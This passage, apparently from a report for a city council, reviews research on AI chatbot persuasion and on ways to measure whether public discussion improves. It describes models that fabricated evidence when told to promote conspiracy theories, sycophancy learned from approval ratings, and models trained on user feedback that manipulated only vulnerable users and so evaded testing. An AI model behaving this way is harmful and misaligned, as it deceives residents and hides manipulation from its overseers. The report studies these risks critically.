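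The developer's choices mattered much more than any natural advantage for the truth. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting the theories, but when it argued against them it still reduced belief by 11 points, almost as much as without the instruction. In the fourth experiment, newer models were told to promote the theories and allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
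|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. All four models now have successors, so the ranking may be out of date. But the experiment shows that a capable model can resist such an instruction, though most leading models in early 2026 did not.

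After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims point by point, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But these corrections came immediately, from a system that knew exactly which claims were false. A resident who is misled before a vote may not hear the correction until afterward, or may never hear it.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After a conversation arguing against the theory, the share willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. Conversations promoting the theory raised that share by no more than 8.8 points for any model. The posts were hypothetical, but if the pattern holds on real networks, false beliefs would spread more slowly than the changes in private opinion would lead us to expect.

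*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers more support for a truth advantage. In its experiments, bare hints were as likely to move people from a true claim to a false one as the reverse, but conversations were more persuasive when the persuader argued for the truth, perhaps because someone defending a false claim is more likely to contradict themselves. This could explain why the results differ from those on conspiracy theories, where participants started out unsure and may have known too little to catch a contradiction. The advantage was smaller for AI than for human persuaders and may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive, so the council shouldn't rely on it.

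### What training for approval teaches

Developers train chatbots on what users like more often than they train them to spread conspiracy theories. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes rated the flattering answer higher too. Rewarding a chatbot based on those preferences teaches it to flatter when flattery is rated above a correct answer.

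In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate those users. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, because the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

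Suppose a manipulative reply raises approval by 50 points among the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it and lowers approval by 30 points among everyone else. Using it on everyone would change average approval by 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 30 = −28.4 points, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would avoid it. A chatbot that could tell them apart would use it only on the 2%, raising average approval by one point. Training would reinforce even this small gain. Engineers who tested the chatbot on typical users would find nothing wrong.

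Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were much simpler than people, so the experiments show what such training can cause, but not how often it does.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in offline tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

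Flattery was less blatant by 2026 but had not disappeared. The model that Naveed and Fain tested often gave in when a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, and in the Princeton audit, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party. These studies cover too few models to show how common the problem is, but the incentive to flatter remains because people still tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. The council can collect thumbs-down ratings to find broken answers, but it shouldn't train on approval from the person the chatbot has just been talking to.

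### Predicting and exposing manipulation

If neither techniques nor approval shows how much a chatbot is influencing people, another model might be able to estimate this from the transcript. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as selling risky investments, or helpful.

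The study first ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations. Eight of the nine scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached only 0.14. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, as they were designed to do. Google DeepMind's study, which used a different model and different topics, also found that a model's use of manipulative techniques was a poor guide to its effects on people.

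Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from their starting belief and the conversation. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, which is much better than the detectors' results but of limited use for any one resident. The best model's typical error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everybody. Giving the models a person's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions.

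Better predictors would also be risky, because a model that accurately predicts how far a reply will shift someone's views can be used to choose more persuasive replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. If the council builds such a model to audit its chatbot, it should not give access to the people and software that train the chatbot.

Another approach is to warn people during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies, highlights the relevant words, and explains the tactic and its possible aim. In an experiment, 488 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards that aim than those who did not, and they judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

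The design of a warning matters because people ignore ones that take effort to read. In earlier interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that hardly anyone used a detailed panel beside the conversation, but people paid attention to short labels under the messages. When the manipulation was obvious, they saw little reason to read the explanations.

Every chatbot in the experiment that produced the 78% figure deserved suspicion, so the experiment can't show how the warnings would affect people's response to honest advice. If the city's tool flagged the nurse's story as an appeal to guilt, residents might discount a true account of a real problem. Like a sincerity filter, the tool could also make more mistakes about one side, so the engineers should compare how often it wrongly flags honest messages from supporters and from opponents before they switch it on.

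AI systems can also be the targets of manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that newer reasoning models had become much more capable of persuasion and manipulation. It also introduces a training method to make models harder to sway, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. If the city let AI agents represent residents on its panel, it would need some such protection, or a persuasive agent could talk the night workers' representative out of asking for a bus. But the training should still let good arguments persuade a representative, because one that never changed its position would be no use in a discussion.

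### Paid participants and ordinary users

Most of these results come from people whom researchers paid for their attention. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from more than 100 experts, likewise says that AI-written content is as effective as human writing "in experimental settings". These results may not carry over to ordinary residents, who may read half an answer and never return.

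Long conversations full of information persuade best but are hard to sustain outside a survey, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider probably the most important limit on their findings. Participants could stop after two turns but averaged seven, which suggests that many enjoyed arguing. Still, they had set aside the time, and nothing else was competing for it. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of quiet persuasion had only about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

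Nature Asia points out that the voters in Lin's experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may have put them on their guard, in which case a chatbot that hid its aim would be more persuasive, or it may have made them listen more patiently than they would at home.

Participants also differ from the public in how they feel about AI. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. The city's chatbot might therefore have the most influence on residents who trust AI but rarely use it, and a study of experienced AI users recruited from an online panel would underestimate its effect on them.

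Ordinary use may be riskier in other ways. A resident might consult the same chatbot for years, at times when she is worried about money or her job. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only once, right after the conversation, and ethics rules rightly kept them from testing high-stakes harms. Google DeepMind's experiments left out vulnerable people and highly personalised techniques. A small effect in a short, safe experiment is therefore weak evidence that long use is harmless.

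The council could learn more by asking residents who already use the chatbot for permission to survey them, then randomly giving some of them a plain page of facts instead for a few weeks. Comparing the two groups a month later would show whether the chatbot had changed opinions on the charge under normal conditions. Most residents would ask only a question or two, so the effect would probably be small and the test would need several thousand volunteers to detect it. A smaller city would have to run the test jointly with other cities that use the same model.

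## Measuring whether discourse has improved

A trial that gives some residents the chatbot and others a plain page of facts can show whether the chatbot changed opinions on the charge, but not whether the change was an improvement. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments had the same limit. To judge the change, the council needs a benchmark, such as how opinions move when ordinary people get balanced information and enough time to argue about it with one another.

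### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to consider it. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they survey the same people again.

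*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging AI. The study took 65 proposals from these polls, covering taxes, benefits, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. In it, 4,088 people in the US each rated the proposals on one topic and were randomly assigned to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked with it about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

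For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such correlation (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so it probably didn't come from answering the questions twice or from merely chatting with an AI. But the control group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak correlation would have been harder to detect.

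The polls and the AI conversations affected disagreement differently. The figures below are for political proposals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Change from before to after | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 (p = 0.02) | +0.03 (p = 0.71) |
| Spread of everyone's opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 |

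The increase in spread relative to the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers hadn't planned to compare party gaps. Still, there is no sign that the AI conversations brought the parties together as the polls did. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, which a person with opposing views is less likely to do, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that people meet their opponents in a deliberative poll but not in a private chat.

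The p-values are evidence that the two sets of changes are related, but not that they are similar. Suppose the council ran its own deliberative poll and got these results.

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change after the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the charge | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Give night workers a discount | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Spend the revenue on buses | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Exempt people who live in the zone | −0.4 | +0.3 |

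The correlation is perfect because the chatbot's figure is always 0.7 higher than the poll's. But deliberation made residents slightly less keen on the charge, while the chatbot made them keener. The engineers would need to compare the size and direction of each change as well as calculate the correlation.

Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A chatbot could produce the same shift in opinion as a poll by different means, such as frightening people. A chatbot with better information than the poll's participants had should sometimes move people the other way, and training would penalize it for that. Hewitt and colleagues describe their benchmark as procedural, because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions should move. But it compares people's final opinions, so training a chatbot on it would reward moving residents toward opinions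 known in advance. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company behind the model.

### Whether the polls are a neutral yardstick

Supporters and opponents of the charge could both accept a random sample, a balanced briefing and experts from each side as a fair way to form an opinion. This is the main argument for using deliberative polls as a standard, and it is a good one. It holds even if a poll changes one party's views more than the other's, since talking to people who disagree with you is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

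But somebody has to write the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". If the briefing on the charge left out the night bus, 200 residents could sincerely discuss the charge for a weekend without hearing about the bus. A chatbot that mentioned the bus would then shift opinions differently from the poll, and would look worse because it was more informative.

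How a discussion is conducted also matters. *Deliberative democracy*, a list of criticisms on a Tufts University site, includes Nancy Fraser's argument that bringing marginalised people into a single discussion with powerful people generally suppresses their voice. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that opinion change is a poor sign of good deliberation because groups can push their members towards extremes.

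Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. All their data came from the United States, and they note that deliberative polling rests on Western liberal traditions that other societies may not share.

The council could test how much its poll depended on the briefing. Two teams, each with supporters and opponents of the charge, could write separate briefings, and the organisers could give each one to a random half of the participants. If the two halves moved in different directions, the poll would be measuring the briefing as much as the public's considered opinion. The test needs more people than most polls have. Enríquez and colleagues note that the cost of facilitators, venues and payments limits even well-funded polls to a few hundred participants. With 150 people per briefing,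 and individual changes that typically vary by 2 points out of 10, the council could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more, which is larger than many of the shifts it would want to study.

I would therefore treat a deliberative poll as a useful additional check rather than a neutral measure. It is most convincing when both sides have approved the briefing before anyone knows the result.

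### Scoring what people say

Another approach is to score the discussion itself. The best-known scale is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and two colleagues designed for parliamentary debates and published in 2003. Coders read each speech and score how well the speaker justifies a position, shows respect, engages with opposing positions and looks for a solution that others could accept.

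Justification depends on the link between a reason and a conclusion. "Scrap the charge" has no justification. "Scrap the charge, there's no night bus" gives a reason but leaves the listener to work out why it matters. "Scrap the charge, because people who finish work after the last bus would have to pay it" states the link, so it scores higher.

Habermas's theory inspired the index, but the index does not score sincerity because coders can't tell from a transcript whether speakers believe what they say. A campaigner who believes nothing in his speech can therefore get the highest score.

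It is also hard to say what counts as a good score. In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers had not established a threshold for high or low quality, so they use a best-practice case for comparison instead. The council could compare discussions held with and without its tools, but it shouldn't announce that residents had met a standard for good discussion.

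### Scoring whether people reason together

A polite, well-justified discussion can leave everyone's thinking unchanged. Niemeyer and colleagues' Deliberative Reason Index measures changes in how people's opinions fit together, without using the transcript. Before and after the discussion, participants privately rate 20 to 40 "considerations", which are statements about the issue such as "the air in the centre is dangerous". They also rank a handful of policies, and these rankings are called "preferences".

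For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations agree (ρ_C) and how closely their rankings of the policies agree (ρ_P). Both are correlations, from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If the two people share a way of reasoning about the issue, the correlations should be similar. People who see the problem alike should want similar things, and people who see it differently should want different things. In the version that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses, the score for a group with n pairs is

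DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ_C − ρ_P|

A group scores 1 if the two correlations match for every pair, and 0 if they differ by 0.5 on average. Suppose a cyclist, a shift worker and a shop owner discuss the charge, and their considerations stay the same.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on preferences before | Agreement on preferences after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and shift worker | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
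| Cyclist and shop owner | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Shift worker and shop owner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the discussion, the differences are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is 1 − (2/3) × 1.8 = −0.2. The cyclist and the shift worker both want clean air and better buses, but they rank the policies in nearly opposite orders because each has taken a side. After the discussion, both favour a charge that starts once there is a night bus, and the score rises to 0.87. The cyclist and the shop owner still disagree, but the index doesn't penalise this because they also disagree about what matters.

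Something similar happened in a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Participants agreed from the start about many of the considerations but not about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this disagreement on misleading claims by environmentalists and developers. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums the researchers studied, all in Western countries. They rose most where the group had first spent time building trust and agreeing on how to talk to one another. Without such preparation, having a direct influence on policy seemed to make reasoning worse when the issue was complex. The council should consider this before it tells its panel that the mediator's statement will go straight to a vote.

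The index doesn't measure whether a group's conclusions are right, which helps to keep it neutral but also limits it. Residents who all wrongly believed that the charge applied on Sundays could get an excellent score. Niemeyer and colleagues also concede that a group might score higher because its members had unconsciously adopted an expert's framing of the issue. They consider this unlikely in a forum where participants hear from several sides, and found no sign of it in their data. It seems much more likely if one chatbot has explained the issue to everybody.

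Flechtner also reports results from 1,980 runs that used the index on language models. In each run, a group of five AI agents answered the survey twice, in most cases after discussing a topic from one of 12 real citizens' assemblies. An automated version of the Discourse Quality Index scored the discussions.

| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality (out of 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
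| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between members' opinions at the start | 18.8 | About 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.21 | +0.26 to +0.37 |

By the first measure, the agents talked as well as people did. But their reasoning score rose less than a third as much as people's, even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, and that rise was within the margin of error. The score rose most on a question about a bridge and fell on contested ethical questions, such as how to treat begging. The agents also had little to reconcile, because their opinions started out much more alike than people's do. When Flechtner gave them personas based on real participants, their opinions started further apart than people's, but the score still didn't improve.

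The models in those runs, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the exact figures may be out of date. The gap between the first two rows is still a good reason not to judge a discussion by how polite it is. Flechtner also thinks the Habermas Machine needs this kind of test. Participants ranked its statements highly, but those rankings don't show whether they had reasoned their way to common ground or the model had just found wording that nobody minded. The council could check which of these its own mediator achieves by giving the panel the survey before and after.

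Testing the mediator on simulated residents would be cheaper, but the results might be misleading. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In two comparisons designed to treat people and agents alike, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Whether an AI group reached consensus was unrelated to whether it was right. The human rate varied from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao counted, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted. A council that reports a consensus rate should therefore say how it counted silent members.

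### Whose way of talking scores well

Scales that reward calm, general arguments may favour people who have learned to argue that way. As Niemeyer and colleagues explain, the political theorist Lynn Sanders objected in 1997 to a narrow view of deliberation for this reason. Iris Marion Young made a related argument. People often see logical deduction and appeals to principle as masculine, and tentative, personal or emotional speech as feminine. A scale that counts only the first style as reasoning will rate some groups as poor reasoners without assessing the content of what they said.

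The evidence is mixed. In a Europe-wide deliberative poll, the least educated participants, particularly those from the edges of the continent, scored lowest on deliberative skill. But the more skilled speakers listened to them respectfully and seemed just as open-minded, so the group as a whole may not have suffered. Another study found that men and women in a forum spoke about equally often and raised about as many topics, as did different racial groups. Speaking equally often doesn't answer Sanders's objection, which is about how people's contributions are valued.

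A gap in scores may arise because the scale penalises a way of speaking, or because some people have had less practice and less help in making their case. To tell these causes apart, the engineers could take 50 real comments, rewrite each one in the style of a council report without changing its claims, and have coders score both versions. If the rewritten comments get higher marks for justification, the coders are rewarding style.

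The council should at least avoid combining justification and respect into one number. The shift worker's furious post about the night bus gives a clear reason and insults the mayor. Separate scores would rate it high on justification and low on respect, which seems right. An average would rate it about the same as a courteous post that gives no reason.

### Experiments that change the conversation

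The scales become more useful when researchers randomly vary features of a conversation and see which scores change. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, did this with 3,303 people in the US and UK. Each person wrote a post about a political issue they cared about. GPT-4 then wrote a reply that disagreed with the post and supposedly came from another social media user. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply was respectful or mocking, offered evidence or just expressed emotion, was open to compromise, and mentioned a political party. Participants answered the reply, and three people coded their answers.

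Respect in a reply raised the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six, and openness to compromise by five. Leaving out the party added four or five points, even compared with naming the participant's own party. Together, the estimates imply a rise from 24% to 47%. The difference was smaller among the roughly 300 people who saw the best or worst combination: 47% with the best and 29% with the worst. Evidence and openness to compromise helped about as much when the reply was rude as when it was respectful.

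The better replies did not change anyone's position on the issue, but evidence and respect made people more willing to accept that others might have valid reasons for disagreeing. King's College London's *The key to better online debate* (2025) quotes Rasmussen as saying that reasoned, respectful debate is valuable even without persuasion. I agree, and this also suits the council, because a tool that improves how residents argue raises far fewer worries about neutrality if it doesn't also change their opinions.

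The definition of high quality needs care before anyone trains a system on it. An answer counted as high quality if it contained no disrespect or partisan attack and either justified a position or signalled willingness to compromise. "Fair enough, I'm sure we can meet in the middle" would qualify, and the shift worker's furious post would not. The emotional replies expressed anger or sadness without giving an argument, so the experiment shows that evidence works better than emotion alone, but not that it works better than the nurse's story, which is both emotional and informative.

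Participants in that study wrote one answer to an imaginary user. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers changed people's real feeds for months and measured many outcomes at once. Polarisation fell slightly on average across the five rankings they tested, but only two rankings had a significant effect on their own. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. The other added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

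The news ranking reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened people's reported experience of social media by 0.068, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because it replaced posts from accounts they followed. It had no significant effect on their knowledge of the news, the outcome it was designed to improve. A council that had chosen only one of these measures could have concluded that the ranking helped, did harm or made no significant difference.

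Across all five rankings, people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Both changes reduce polarisation by narrowing the gap between those feelings, but feeling cooler towards one's own party isn't obviously an improvement. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence, although general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

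They had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and none had changed, at least one would still pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This is less of a concern because *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a similar effect from a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. Users felt better about the other party when they saw a smaller amount of hostile partisan content, and worse when they saw more.

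Other experiments have measured the discussion's content. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot could widen the range of arguments even when users knew it was an AI. *Beyond Moderation* describes a system that drafts statements for people to vote on between rounds of discussion and suggests what to talk about next. The system led to more nuanced conversations, especially for people who began with extreme views. The range of arguments is a promising measure for the city because it would show whether anyone had brought up the night bus. The engineers should count only arguments that residents take up themselves, since a bot can widen the range just by posting a list of them.

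### Testing the speaker instead of the audience

All these measures are slow because they need people. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes an open set of tests that check the AI system itself for what it calls epistemic virtues. Some tests use mirrored prompts, which swap the company, ideology or client in a scenario, or swap the opinion the user seems to hold. Other tests cover qualities that mirrored prompts can't assess.

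A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers can measure this with a scoring rule that gives the lowest expected penalty for an honest estimate, such as (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot's evidence supports a 70% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth. If it says 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% raises the penalty to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. The council can run this test only on predictions whose outcomes can be checked, so it could test claims about traffic but not claims about fairness.

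Clarity tests would penalise vague wording that hides what the system is committing itself to, such as "effects on traffic may vary". Thoroughness tests would check that a summary includes representative points from different sides. For precision, Forethought suggests a "pedantic mode", in which a tester extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and checks each against sources. An ordinary fact-checker would pass the selective statistic about the number 9 bus because it is true. But many readers would wrongly take it to mean that buses in general became 12 minutes faster, and a pedantic tester might notice that implication and fail the statistic.

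Forethought also suggests varying the tests periodically, so that developers can't train their systems to pass a fixed exam. Scores from different years would then no longer be comparable, though keeping a small, secret set of questions unchanged would help. These proposals have no results so far, and a good score would describe only the chatbot, because residents could still skim a precise, well-calibrated answer and come away with the wrong idea.

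### What each measure misses

A quiz on settled facts would show whether residents had understood the answer, but the choice of questions can still favour a side. If eight of ten questions are about falling traffic and none is about what night workers would pay, a chatbot that campaigns for the charge will appear to educate people. Supporters and opponents should each write half the questions, and an editor should check the answers.

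Polarisation scores are easier to game. If supporters rate the charge at 8 and opponents at 3, a chatbot that persuades the opponents to rate it 7 shrinks the gap from 5 points to 1. The council would record a large drop in polarisation, although its chatbot had only persuaded opponents to support the charge. This is plausible, because *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in which AI chatbots significantly reduced polarisation.

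It is worth asking residents whether they felt heard, since people who don't feel heard will stop taking part. But Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation to challenge, and approval scores like those in the PARETO study don't show whether an answer is accurate. Ratings of a conversation are also a poor guide to how much it changes opinions. In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants rated GPT-5 below the other models on most qualities, yet the six models changed opinions by similar amounts. Success would be harder to fake in a test where an opponent writes down a resident's view, without the chatbot's help, and the resident judges whether it is right.

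| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether residents know settled facts, such as the price and the traffic figures | Whether they understand one another's reasons | Teach the quiz answers, or only the facts that help one side |
| Polarisation | Whether the sides have moved closer in opinion or feeling | Which side moved, and why | Persuade one side to give in, or make people dislike their own side |
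| Reason-giving | Whether people justify their positions and answer objections | Sincerity, truth, and good points in an unfamiliar style | Rewrite residents' comments so that they sound reasoned |
| Feeling heard | Whether residents think others have understood them | Whether anyone has, and whether it affected the result | Flatter people, or repeat their views back to them |
| Accuracy | Whether the system's claims are true | Omissions, slanted selection, and what readers take away | Say very little, or stick to trivial facts |
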